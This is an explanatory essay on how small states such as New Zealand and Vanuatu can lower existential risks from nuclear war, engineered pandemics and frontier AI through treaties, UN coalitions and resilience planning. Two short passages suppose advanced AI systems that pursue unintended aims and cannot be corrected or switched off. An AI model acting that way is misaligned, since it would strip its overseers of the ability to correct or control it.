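# How small countries can reduce existential risk by working with like-minded states

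## Small states, existential risk and how treaties are made

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are three possible human-made sources of such risk. A small state, meaning a country with little influence of its own in world affairs, has almost no direct control over any of them. But it has the legal right to vote at the United Nations, sign treaties and bring some cases before international courts. It can also work with like-minded states, which are countries that share an aim on one issue and coordinate on it, even if they disagree on others.

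### The risks

The definition follows the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry funded. A catastrophe counts as existential even if some people survive, provided they could never rebuild society. The project's long list of risks includes extreme climate change, global totalitarianism and asteroid strikes. The three discussed here are nuclear war, pandemics and frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

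The blast, fire and radiation from an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably not kill everyone in either country. The larger danger is nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if smoke from the fires blocked sunlight. In one model that the Global Priorities Project describes, an exchange of 4,000 weapons lowers global temperatures by around 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years, though some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. Other models suggest that a regional war with only 100 weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation, but the project thinks this may be too pessimistic. The climate effects are very uncertain, but if the models are roughly right, a small country could not rely on distance and neutrality to protect it.

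Natural disease seems unlikely to cause human extinction. Of the 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500, biologists attribute 31 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians among those 31 lived all over the globe as humans do. Disease rarely causes extinction partly because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has fewer chances to spread. A person designing a pathogen might avoid that trade-off, and laboratories have already altered avian flu so that it might pass between people, so concern centres on engineered pandemics. To cause extinction, an engineered pathogen would still have to be extremely infectious and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached, though one that fell well short of that could kill millions.

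Researchers have no smoke model or extinction record from which to estimate the risk from AI. The main argument for concern is that developers may build systems that are more capable than people at most tasks but lack the aims the developers intended, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. People could also misuse AI, for instance by using a model to help design a pathogen of the kind just described. Researchers disagree widely about how likely either scenario is.

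One rich country might deflect an asteroid by itself, but preventing nuclear war takes cooperation from most or all states. Lower risk is also a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it contributes, so each government has a reason to leave the effort to others.

### What makes a state small

Scholars have never agreed on what a small state is. *Breaking the paradigm(s)* (Willis, 2021) reviews about sixty years of attempted definitions, most of which use either a quantitative measure or a comparison of power.

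Small states are usually defined by population. The World Bank and the Commonwealth set the limit at 1.5 million people, which gives about 45 small states. The common limit at the United Nations is 10 million, which comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries with populations "near or under" that figure (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024, *Small States and the Multilateral System*). Any such limit is arbitrary and groups very different countries together. In Willis's figures, Israel and Papua New Guinea each have around 9 million people, but Israel spends more than 250 times as much on its armed forces. It also has nuclear weapons.

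The alternative is to call a state small when it is much weaker than the states it deals with. This is closer to what matters in diplomacy, but whether a state counts as small then depends on which states it is compared with. Mexico is far weaker than the United States, yet hardly anyone calls it small. New Zealand campaigned as a small state for a seat on the UN Security Council and won one in 2014, but its Pacific island neighbours see a major aid donor with the means to dominate a regional meeting.

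Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, suggested in 1969 classifying states by what their leaders think they can do, on a scale from "system-determining" to "system-ineffectual". Leaders of a great power believe it can have a large effect on the international system alone. Leaders of a middle power believe it cannot do this alone but might in a small group or through an international institution. Leaders of a small power believe it will make no significant difference even in a small group. If those leaders are right, which is an empirical question, small-state diplomacy on existential risk is close to pointless.

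For most purposes, a small state can be defined loosely as a country with little influence of its own or, where a number is needed, as one with fewer than 10 million people. A middle power is a country below the great powers but with enough economic or diplomatic weight to matter in a coalition, such as Canada, Brazil or South Korea. In writing on disarmament and AI, many proposals for "middle powers" include small states. The New Agenda Coalition, which has pressed for nuclear disarmament since 1998, is often called a middle-power initiative, but two of its members, Ireland and New Zealand, have between five and six million people each.

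Small states also differ in wealth and security policy. Norway, Finland, Austria, Singapore and Barbados all have fewer than 10 million people, and all are used as examples of what small states can do. Norway has a state investment fund worth well over a trillion dollars. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, stopped paying its foreign commercial creditors in 2018 and went to the International Monetary Fund for help. A rich small state can pay for research, host a conference and keep specialists on hand for years of talks, while a poor one may have a single diplomat covering disarmament along with everything else. Austria is neutral. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Finnish combat aircraft supported a NATO nuclear exercise in October 2025. A plan that works for Norway may therefore be no use to Barbados, and Finland may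 not want to say everything that Austria can about nuclear weapons.

### From declaration to treaty

Small states care about international rules because they have little else to protect them. Lupel and colleagues quote Guyana's ambassador to the UN, who said after Russia invaded Ukraine that the question for a small state was "who's next?" But there is no world parliament to pass international rules, so they generally come about because governments agree to them.

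The easiest form of agreement to reach is a declaration, in which governments state what they believe or intend without taking on a legal duty. Ministers can issue one at the end of a summit without a vote in any parliament. A government that later ignores it may suffer some embarrassment but faces no other penalty. Declarations can still matter if states build on them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, was not legally binding. Governments took another eighteen years to agree the texts of two treaties that turned most of it into law.

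A treaty is an agreement that its parties intend to be binding in international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the rules for making one. Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording but commits nobody. Governments then sign. For most large treaties, signing only shows an intention to join, though a signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government commits itself by ratifying the treaty, which means formally declaring that it accepts the treaty as binding, usually after its parliament has approved. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is one reason some treaties it has signed have gone unratified for decades.

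A treaty binds the states that ratify it only once it enters into force, and the negotiators choose what triggers this. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified, so thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Negotiators can instead require a set number of ratifications from any states. Willing states can then start without the others, but the treaty may not bind the states whose conduct it was meant to change.

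A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that it will not accept a particular provision or will accept it only in modified form. The Vienna Convention does not allow this where the treaty forbids reservations or where the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Reservations can weaken a treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which reduced the ban between those states to a promise not to use the weapons first.

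States can leave a treaty by withdrawing from it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five of its members give up nuclear weapons, allows a party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Some treaties also expire. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did so in February 2026 with no replacement. Kristensen and Korda point out that this also ended the official data on deployments that the two governments had declared under the treaty.

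All these steps rest on consent, so a treaty binds only its parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear arsenals do not breach it. States can sometimes be bound in other ways. If most states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, the practice can become customary law and bind countries that never signed anything, although a state that objected from the beginning may be exempt. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but each of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto a decision. The World Health Organization can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. Where none of these routes works, a treaty's supporters can hope that it will create a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct, and that outsiders will feel some pressure to respect it, though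 how much is disputed.

### Consensus and majority voting

Who can adopt a treaty's text, and by what vote, matters a great deal to small states. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision by objecting, so Barbados formally has the same power as China. But a great power can withstand the resentment that follows a veto, while a small state that depends on the others for trade, aid or protection will think hard before using one. An advantage of consensus is that when a text is adopted, the most powerful participants have at least agreed not to oppose it.

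Negotiations that require consensus often end without agreement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seek consensus at periodic review conferences. The latest, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to produce no outcome document, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a statement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At the 2022 conference, only Russia objected to the final draft.

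Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, whatever its size, and important questions need two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 108 countries in the Forum of Small States voted together, they would have a simple majority, but with every member voting they would be 21 short of two-thirds. A majority can open negotiations that a great power opposes and adopt the resulting treaty, but it cannot make that power ratify it. Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and a treaty that passes by 150 votes still binds only the countries that join it. States that want a new rule can therefore wait, perhaps forever, for a text that powerful states will accept, or they can write a stronger one among themselves and try to persuade powerful states to join later.

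### Who holds the dangerous capabilities

Nuclear weapons and AI computing are concentrated in a few countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In January 2026 they held an estimated 12,187 warheads, of which SIPRI counts about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the total, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. China has about 620 and is adding to them faster than any other state. AI computing is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, all part of American companies, and puts OpenAI's computing in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.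 A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but few of the chips stay in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

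## What a small state can do alone, and where that stops

A small state can act against existential risk without anyone's permission by banning nuclear weapons from its ports, regulating its laboratories, funding research, or storing fuel and food. How much this helps depends on the risk. For some global public goods, one country's effort is enough for everybody, but for others a small country could spend its whole budget and make no visible difference.

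### Four kinds of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose contributions determine how much of the good everyone gets. He explained most of the scheme in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter each on single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate efforts and mutual restraint.

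Some problems, such as deflecting an asteroid or inventing a vaccine, depend on a single best effort, where only the largest contribution counts. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both the Salk and the Sabin polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them since. Some technical work on AI safety is similar. If one group finds a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended, and publishes it, every developer can use it, though some may not. A small state's effort is wasted if a larger country is already doing the same work better. But a good research group costs far less than an army, and a rich small state can afford several.

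In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the smallest contribution. Smallpox eradication needed every country to eliminate the disease, and one failure would have undone the rest. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this category, because a pathogen released in any country could reach all the others. Engineered pandemics fit the category only roughly, because a country that cuts its own chance of a laboratory leak lowers the world's total risk by about that amount, whatever the others do. A small state that has a high-security laboratory, or a company that makes DNA to order, can therefore remove some risk by regulating it well, but no more than the state was creating.

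The outcome of an aggregate effort depends on the sum of all contributions. Greenhouse gas emissions are the usual example, and Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much either way. The number of nuclear warheads in the world is also a sum, and a state that owns none cannot reduce it.

Mutual restraint is harder because every country gains if all of them refrain from something, but each would like to be the exception. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Nuclear arms races have this structure, and a race between AI developers may have it too, if each would slow down provided the others did. The restraint has to come from those able to race, so a state with no arsenal or frontier laboratory removes almost no risk by renouncing one. A few small states are exceptions. Sweden and Switzerland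 both worked on the option of building nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so their decisions to stop closed off a real possibility. Israel has an arsenal it could give up.

AI risk may belong to more than one of these types. If a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the least careful of the capable developers, which makes prevention a weakest-link problem among a few companies. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China, so for now a small state's own precautions don't affect the outcome. If dangerous capabilities became cheap enough for developers almost anywhere to reach, small states' own rules would matter, but so would every other country's, and Barrett argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of countries grows.

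### When acting alone pays

Some goods, such as a vaccine, are either supplied or not. By Barrett's test, a country will probably supply such a good for everyone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If only the combined benefits of several countries exceed the cost, they will have to coordinate.

A rough version of this test needs only population figures. Suppose a measure costs *c* and is worth *B* to the world, and each country benefits in proportion to its population. A country with a share *s* of the world's people gains *sB*. If it cares only about its own citizens, it should pay for the measure alone when *sB* > *c*, which means *B*/*c* > 1/*s*.

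New Zealand has about 5.3 million people, or 0.065% of the world's population, so 1/*s* is about 1,540. If a measure gave the world $1,000 in benefits for every dollar New Zealand spent, New Zealand would get back 65 cents, so by this reasoning it should not fund the measure.

Very few measures would repay a small state that funded them alone. Barrett thinks smallpox eradication may have been the best investment ever made in a global public good. His chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods compares present-value benefits of about $45 billion with $98 million of international assistance, a ratio of 459 to 1. The true ratio was lower, because this leaves out what the poor countries with smallpox spent themselves. If New Zealand had paid the whole $98 million and received benefits in proportion to its present share of world population, it would have got back about 30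 cents on the dollar.

A coalition with a combined share *S* faces the same test with *S* in place of *s*. The six members of the New Agenda Coalition, including New Zealand, Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, have about 530 million people, or 6.5% of the world's population. For them the threshold falls from 1,540 to about 15, and smallpox eradication would have repaid them about thirty times its full cost.

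A coalition that passes the test may still fall apart. If a measure is worth 100 times its cost, countries with 1% of the world's people between them would find it worthwhile. Sixteen countries the size of New Zealand have just over 1%. If one leaves, the other fifteen have slightly under 1% and should drop the measure, so each member has a reason to stay. In a coalition of twenty, any one member could leave, save its contribution and still enjoy the benefit, because the other nineteen would carry on. This free riding gets more tempting as the coalition grows, unless the members can penalise countries that stay out.

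This assumes that a government cares only about its own people. Most rich countries give foreign aid, so they presumably put some weight on foreigners. If a benefit to a foreigner counts for *w* times as much as the same benefit to a citizen, the country's gain becomes [*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)]*B*. There are about 1,540 foreigners for every New Zealander, so even a small *w* makes a large difference. If New Zealand gave a foreigner 1% of the weight of a citizen, its threshold would fall from 1,540 to 94. If it valued everyone equally, any measure worth more to the world than it cost would pass, and the difficulty would be choosing among such measures.

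Valuing future people also raises the benefit. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, looked 1,000 years ahead, assumed a stable New Zealand population of six million, and discounted later years at 1% a year. On those assumptions, New Zealanders already alive have 70 million years of life at stake and those not yet born have 515 million. They valued each year of life at NZ$45,000, about the country's output per person, and calculated that it would be rational to spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe in the next year. That figure falls to about NZ$3.2 billion if only people now alive count, or about NZ$8.4 billion if everyone counts but the discount rate is 3%.

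On Boyd and Wilson's main assumptions, including future citizens makes the benefit about eight times larger and lowers New Zealand's threshold to about 180. If the benefit to other countries grew by the same factor, also giving foreigners a 1% weight would lower the threshold to about 11. Boyd and Wilson do not claim to know which of these values New Zealanders hold, and want the government to find out through surveys and citizen juries.

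The NZ$26 billion is what removing the risk would be worth, but New Zealand may not be able to remove it at any price. It is hard to see what the country could buy that would rule out a war between the United States and Russia. If the most it could do were to cut the 0.1% risk by a thousandth, the same assumptions would justify spending NZ$26 million, which could still pay for many diplomats. Boyd and Wilson add that working with other countries could greatly reduce the cost to New Zealand.

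### Free riding in alliances

Military alliances provide some evidence on whether small states leave the cost of shared goods to others. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both face the same costs, but Big Atlantis places a higher total value on defence. Each would buy some defence on its own. Once they are allied, Little Atlantis gets more protection from Big Atlantis than it would have bought for itself, so it stops paying. In a more realistic version, the money Little Atlantis saves makes it richer and it spends some of this on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share.

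NATO's figures for 1964 fitted this fairly well. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Norway 3.9%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the fourteen members listed, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was about 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

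Large allies may get something for the extra money they spend, so small allies are not obviously exploiting them. E-IR, a website on international relations, summarises the objections that heavy spending can reinforce a large ally's dominance over the others, that some of the money goes to its own arms industry, and that it can use its forces for purposes unrelated to the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser expected this uneven spending to disappear in times of exceptional danger. Britain, for example, did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. Small states might likewise pay more to prevent a catastrophe if they thought it was close, though by then it might be too late.

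Smallpox eradication had a similar problem in peacetime. About a third of the $98 million in outside help came from compulsory contributions to the World Health Organization. The rest came from voluntary contributions by governments, which Barrett calls "miserly".

### New Zealand's nuclear-free policy

In the 1980s New Zealand made a sacrifice to oppose nuclear weapons, which a simple free rider would not have done. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to keep out nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. New Zealand was then allied with Australia and the United States under the ANZUS treaty of 1951. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship was carrying nuclear weapons, so the Americans could not promise to send a ship without them.

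In early 1985 the United States asked New Zealand to accept a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, an old, conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges. It very probably had none on board, but New Zealand could not be sure and refused. The United States cancelled joint exercises, cut back the intelligence it shared and, in August 1986, suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand.

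Parliament turned the policy into law in June 1987. The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act bans nuclear weapons from the country and nuclear-powered ships from its internal waters. The prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying nuclear weapons. Because the prime minister makes this judgement, the United States does not have to say whether its ships carry them.

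The policy did less harm than its opponents feared. The United States did not impose trade sanctions, and Australia kept its defence ties with New Zealand. But New Zealand's armed forces lost most of their training with the Americans for a generation, and its ministers found it harder to get meetings in Washington. Relations recovered slowly, and the first American warship to visit in over thirty years, the USS *Sampson*, arrived in November 2016, after the prime minister approved the visit under the 1987 Act.

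It is difficult to find anything that the ban changed abroad. No nuclear-armed state gave up a weapon because of it, and ships that could not dock in Auckland docked somewhere else. American officials worried that other allies would copy New Zealand, which is partly why they reacted so strongly, but none went as far. Denmark may have come closest. In April 1988 its parliament voted to make the government remind visiting warships that Denmark did not accept nuclear weapons. The prime minister called an election over the vote, and the next government settled for weaker wording. Denmark had declared in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, however, so it hardly needed New Zealand's example. (It did not keep strictly to this, and tacitly let the United States store some in Greenland until about 1965.)

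Later events can make the policy look more successful than it was. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. This removed much of the reason for the original quarrel, but Bush was responding to the collapse of Soviet power. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen by more than 80% from its peak of about 70,000 in 1986, but nearly all of that reduction took place in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia.

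The policy therefore probably had a *B* close to zero as a way of preventing nuclear war. *B* may even have been negative if American officials were right that a ban by every ally would have weakened deterrence, though supporters of the ban thought deterrence was itself the danger. The policy is easier to defend for its benefits to New Zealand, which became a less likely target and no longer had to worry about a nuclear accident in one of its harbours. The country also gained a reputation for independence on nuclear weapons, which helped when it later campaigned alongside other countries.

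### Surviving a catastrophe

A small state can do much more by itself to survive a catastrophe than to prevent one. If New Zealand stores diesel for its farms, New Zealanders get nearly all of the benefit, so the calculation above no longer discourages the spending. Barrett expects governments to reason like this about bioterrorism. Since none can count on the others to stop an attack, each is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

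A single society that still had working power stations, hospitals and universities might also help the rest of humanity to rebuild, and so keep a catastrophe from becoming existential. In Barrett's terms this would be a single best effort, and small islands are among the places best able to make it.

In a 2020 study in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson ranked 20 island states as refuges from a pandemic that threatened human survival. Each had more than 250,000 people and no land border. They scored the islands in nine areas covering population, location, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. They presented the ranking as a demonstration of a method, and different weights might change the order. The scores also left out how quickly each government could close its border, which might matter most in a pandemic.

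Their later study of nuclear winter looked for islands that could still feed themselves after a severe loss of sunlight, then compared those islands on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. New Zealand's advantage is that it normally exports so much food. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd estimated in 2023 that these exports contain nearly four times as much energy as New Zealanders eat. In their worst scenario, nuclear winter cuts production by 61%, but the remaining export food would still provide about one and a half times what the population needs.

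Producing that food takes fuel and machinery, and New Zealand imports both. Its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, conclude that a long breakdown in trade and the cooling itself would be among the main dangers to New Zealand from a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. Farms could run out of diesel, and power stations and water systems out of spare parts. They suggest measures including fuel reserves for farming and transport, biofuel from canola, tallow or wood, and a payment system that works offline. They also suggest agreements with Australia on vaccines and essential supplies, which may make survival easier than it would be alone.

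Distance helps most against disease. In 1918 American Samoa quarantined ships and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, let in an infected ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. New Zealand closed its own border to nearly all foreigners in March 2020, and by the end of 2021 about 50 people there had died of Covid-19. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, report that the country's pandemic plan was written for influenza and that officials had not previously considered border closure or managed quarantine. The closure worked partly because the rest of the world kept functioning. Cargo ships still came, and New Zealand could wait for vaccines that other countries had developed.

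New Zealand's isolation would probably do little to protect it from advanced AI. A system able to defeat human efforts to control it could reach the country through the same networks as everywhere else. A country that expects to survive a nuclear war or a pandemic also has slightly less to gain from preventing one, but the harm to everyone else is still a good reason to work on prevention.

Planning for disasters on this scale is cheap, but New Zealand has done little of it. According to Boyd and Wilson, its 2019 National Disaster Resilience Strategy does not mention global catastrophic risks. The government also keeps a register of reportedly 42 national risks, but had not published it when they wrote, so outside experts could not check it for omissions. A draft government briefing on long-term hazards, released in August 2025, concentrated on familiar natural hazards and left out nuclear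 war and engineered pandemics. Boyd and Wilson want an independent body to assess such risks in public, perhaps under a parliamentary commissioner. They are advocates as well as researchers, and Boyd runs a charity that promotes islands as refuges, but readers can easily check for themselves what the published strategy covers.

The public seems to support government planning for catastrophes. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults, weighted to match the population. It found that 66% wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated agency to monitor the risks. Only 8% to 15% were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. People who trusted scientists were more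 likely to be in favour, while political orientation made no major difference. These questions were about planning and monitoring at home, which cost a government very little. They did not measure how much New Zealanders would pay to make a nuclear war less likely, when more than 99.9% of those who benefited would live in other countries.

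## How like-minded states form a coalition and win votes

A small state that wants to make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely has to persuade other governments. At the UN General Assembly it can reach nearly all of them at once, and none has a veto. Small states have won large majorities there, though usually for a recommendation, a study or a request to a court.

### The arithmetic of the General Assembly

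If all 193 UN members vote, a proposal needs 97 votes for a simple majority and 129 for two-thirds. On recent UN population estimates, about 100 members have fewer than 10 million people each, which gives them barely enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution on their own. Together they have around 310 million people, or a little under 4% of the world's population. The 129 least populous members, enough for a two-thirds majority, have roughly 9%, while India and China together have about 35% but only two votes.

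The number of votes needed is usually lower, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. In May 2026 it passed a climate resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 members abstaining and 16 not voting. Of the 149 votes that counted, a simple majority required 75 and a two-thirds majority 100. A coalition therefore benefits from persuading an opponent to abstain, which is a smaller request than asking it to vote in favour.

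The "important questions" that need two-thirds include recommendations on peace and security, the UN budget and the admission of new members. Most other questions need only a simple majority. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43 to ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, for an opinion on nuclear weapons. That was three votes short of two-thirds.

A majority in the UN General Assembly can also open treaty negotiations or set up an expert panel. In late 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The committee approved it with 144 members in favour and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom against. Any of the three could have vetoed a decision in the Security Council, but they have no veto in the Assembly.

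The General Assembly has almost no power to bind its members outside the UN's own budget. For example, it can require France to help pay for a study of nuclear war, but it can't require France to act on the findings.

### Building a coalition

Successful coalitions often begin with a narrow request. Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, proposed that the General Assembly meet within ten days of any Security Council veto to debate it. Abolishing the veto would have required amending the UN Charter, and any of the five permanent members can block an amendment. The Assembly adopted Liechtenstein's proposal in 2022 without a vote, though permanent members still cast vetoes.

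The next step is to assemble a core group of a few states that start the initiative, draft its texts and recruit others. The group should come from several regions, since a proposal from five European governments is easy to dismiss as a European one. Each member can also sound out its neighbours and report their objections early. Lupel and colleagues describe a 2016 Security Council resolution on protecting hospitals and medical staff in war. New Zealand began it, five countries from five continents led the drafting, and 85 states co-sponsored it.

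The group then needs evidence that other governments will trust more than its members' own claims. It can ask for an official study, as Ireland and New Zealand did, or build expertise at home. Between 2003 and 2010, Switzerland made twenty submissions to the talks on the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Lupel and colleagues say these submissions steered the talks and helped prevent deadlock.

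One or two members of the core group write a first text, called a zero draft, which the group revises and sends to every mission in New York. Other delegations then ask for changes at informal meetings. Writing the first text is an advantage because others have to argue for any change, and many delegations will only have time to object to a few paragraphs.

Meanwhile the group recruits co-sponsors, governments that put their names to the text before the vote. A long list shows undecided governments that the proposal is likely to pass and that they won't be alone in supporting it. Governments trade some of this support. They often exchange promises of votes in UN elections, and one may co-sponsor another's resolution expecting a favour in return. They also bargain over the wording. The Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, without a vote. A core group that wants consensus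 has to satisfy the most reluctant governments, so the text tends to get weaker as support for it grows.

Longer negotiations need someone to chair them, and small states often get the job because larger ones find them less threatening. Ireland and Kenya jointly led the talks on the UN's development goals for 2030. They produced the paper the talks started from, insisted that nobody make major changes to the draft, and set tight deadlines to force concessions. A chair strongly influences which compromises get considered but has to look impartial, so a government that badly wants a particular outcome may do better to let a friendly state chair the talks.

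Campaign groups and scientists do much of the work that a small foreign ministry lacks the staff to do. They can draft legal arguments, brief delegations and publicly criticise a government when other diplomats are reluctant to. According to Lupel and colleagues, such partners were critical to the High Seas Treaty and to the 2023 agreement on a fund for countries damaged by climate change. Singapore's UN mission was a partner in their project, and nearly all their examples are successes, so they provide little evidence of how often such coalitions fail.

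### Vanuatu and the climate opinion

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 319,000 people, took nearly all these steps between 2019 and 2026. It wanted the ICJ to say what international law requires states to do about climate change. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion on any legal question.

Other island states had tried before Vanuatu. Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives explored a climate case in 2002. Palau and the Marshall Islands sought to bring the question before the court in 2011, but the idea did not win enough support, according to Axios' *What an International Court of Justice climate ruling could do* (2023). Axios attributes Vanuatu's later success largely to changes in emissions and the climate since then. Vanuatu also had more help than the earlier states.

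The campaign began in 2019 as a class project by 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji. They won over Vanuatu's government and wrote to Jorge Viñuales, a law professor at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *Seeking climate justice at the 'world court'* describes how he spent the Christmas holidays drafting a question for the court. A small law firm in Guam took on the case. Vanuatu announced its plan in September 2021.

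A year later, Vanuatu's UN mission formed a core group of 18 states from every UN region. Journalists for Justice report that each sent its ambassador and legal or technical experts to work on a zero draft, starting from a text by Vanuatu's own lawyers. Costa Rica and Morocco knew the process because they had just been in the core group for the resolution on the right to a healthy environment. Only half of Vanuatu's core group were small by the 10-million limit, although Human Rights Watch (2023) called most of the countries behind the resolution small. The larger members included Germany, Bangladesh, Vietnam and Angola. Their involvement probably helped, since neither rich countries nor large developing ones could treat the request as purely an island matter.

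Campaigners gave the coalition more staff than Vanuatu could have paid for. Houniuhi, Shetye and colleagues, who are part of the movement, say its contributions included legal advice, expert briefings for delegations and help with drafting. More than 220 organisations asked foreign ministers to support the resolution.

By the time the Assembly met on 29 March 2023, the resolution had 132 co-sponsors, three more than two-thirds of all members. The United States and China had not co-sponsored it, and the United States said the process could complicate efforts to cooperate on climate change. Either country could have demanded a vote, but would have lost it. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, the first time it had done so for a request for an advisory opinion, according to The Nation's *Inside the Youth Campaign*.

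The Assembly asked the court what states are obliged to do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm. Benoit Mayer, a specialist in international law in Hong Kong, warned that the court might give a clear answer that was the opposite of what the supporters wanted.

The case drew more participants than any other in the court's history. States and international organisations filed 91 written statements, and 96 states and 11 organisations spoke at the hearings in December 2024, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The judges gave a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. The American Society of International Law says only four earlier advisory opinions in nearly 80 years had been unanimous.

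The court's findings were about as strong as the supporters could have hoped. The judges found that customary law and human rights law also oblige states to protect the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties or decide to leave them. This rejected some states' argument that the treaties were the only relevant law. *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, published by the Canadian research institute IISD, describes several further findings. Parties to the Paris Agreement must make their national climate plans as ambitious as they can. A state that fails to act against emissions, including those from fossil fuel subsidies or exploration licences, may be committing an internationally wrongful act. It may then owe compensation if the injured country can show a clear causal link between the act and the damage. The court did not say whether any particular state had broken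 the law.

The opinion is not binding, but the obligations it describes are if the judges have read the law correctly, and governments will find it hard to argue that all fourteen got it wrong. Judges elsewhere have already cited the opinion in climate cases. But an injured country cannot simply take a large emitter back to the ICJ for damages, because the court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

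Vanuatu then found it harder to get the Assembly to endorse the opinion. Its January 2026 draft included an international register of damage to collect evidence of losses from climate change. Large emitters usually oppose anything that might lead to claims against them. According to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*, citing the Associated Press, the United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft. The core group continued but dropped the register, as TAG24's *UN General Assembly passes resolution reinforcing nations' climate change obligations* reports. The Assembly rejected amendments from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait that would have weakened the text further.

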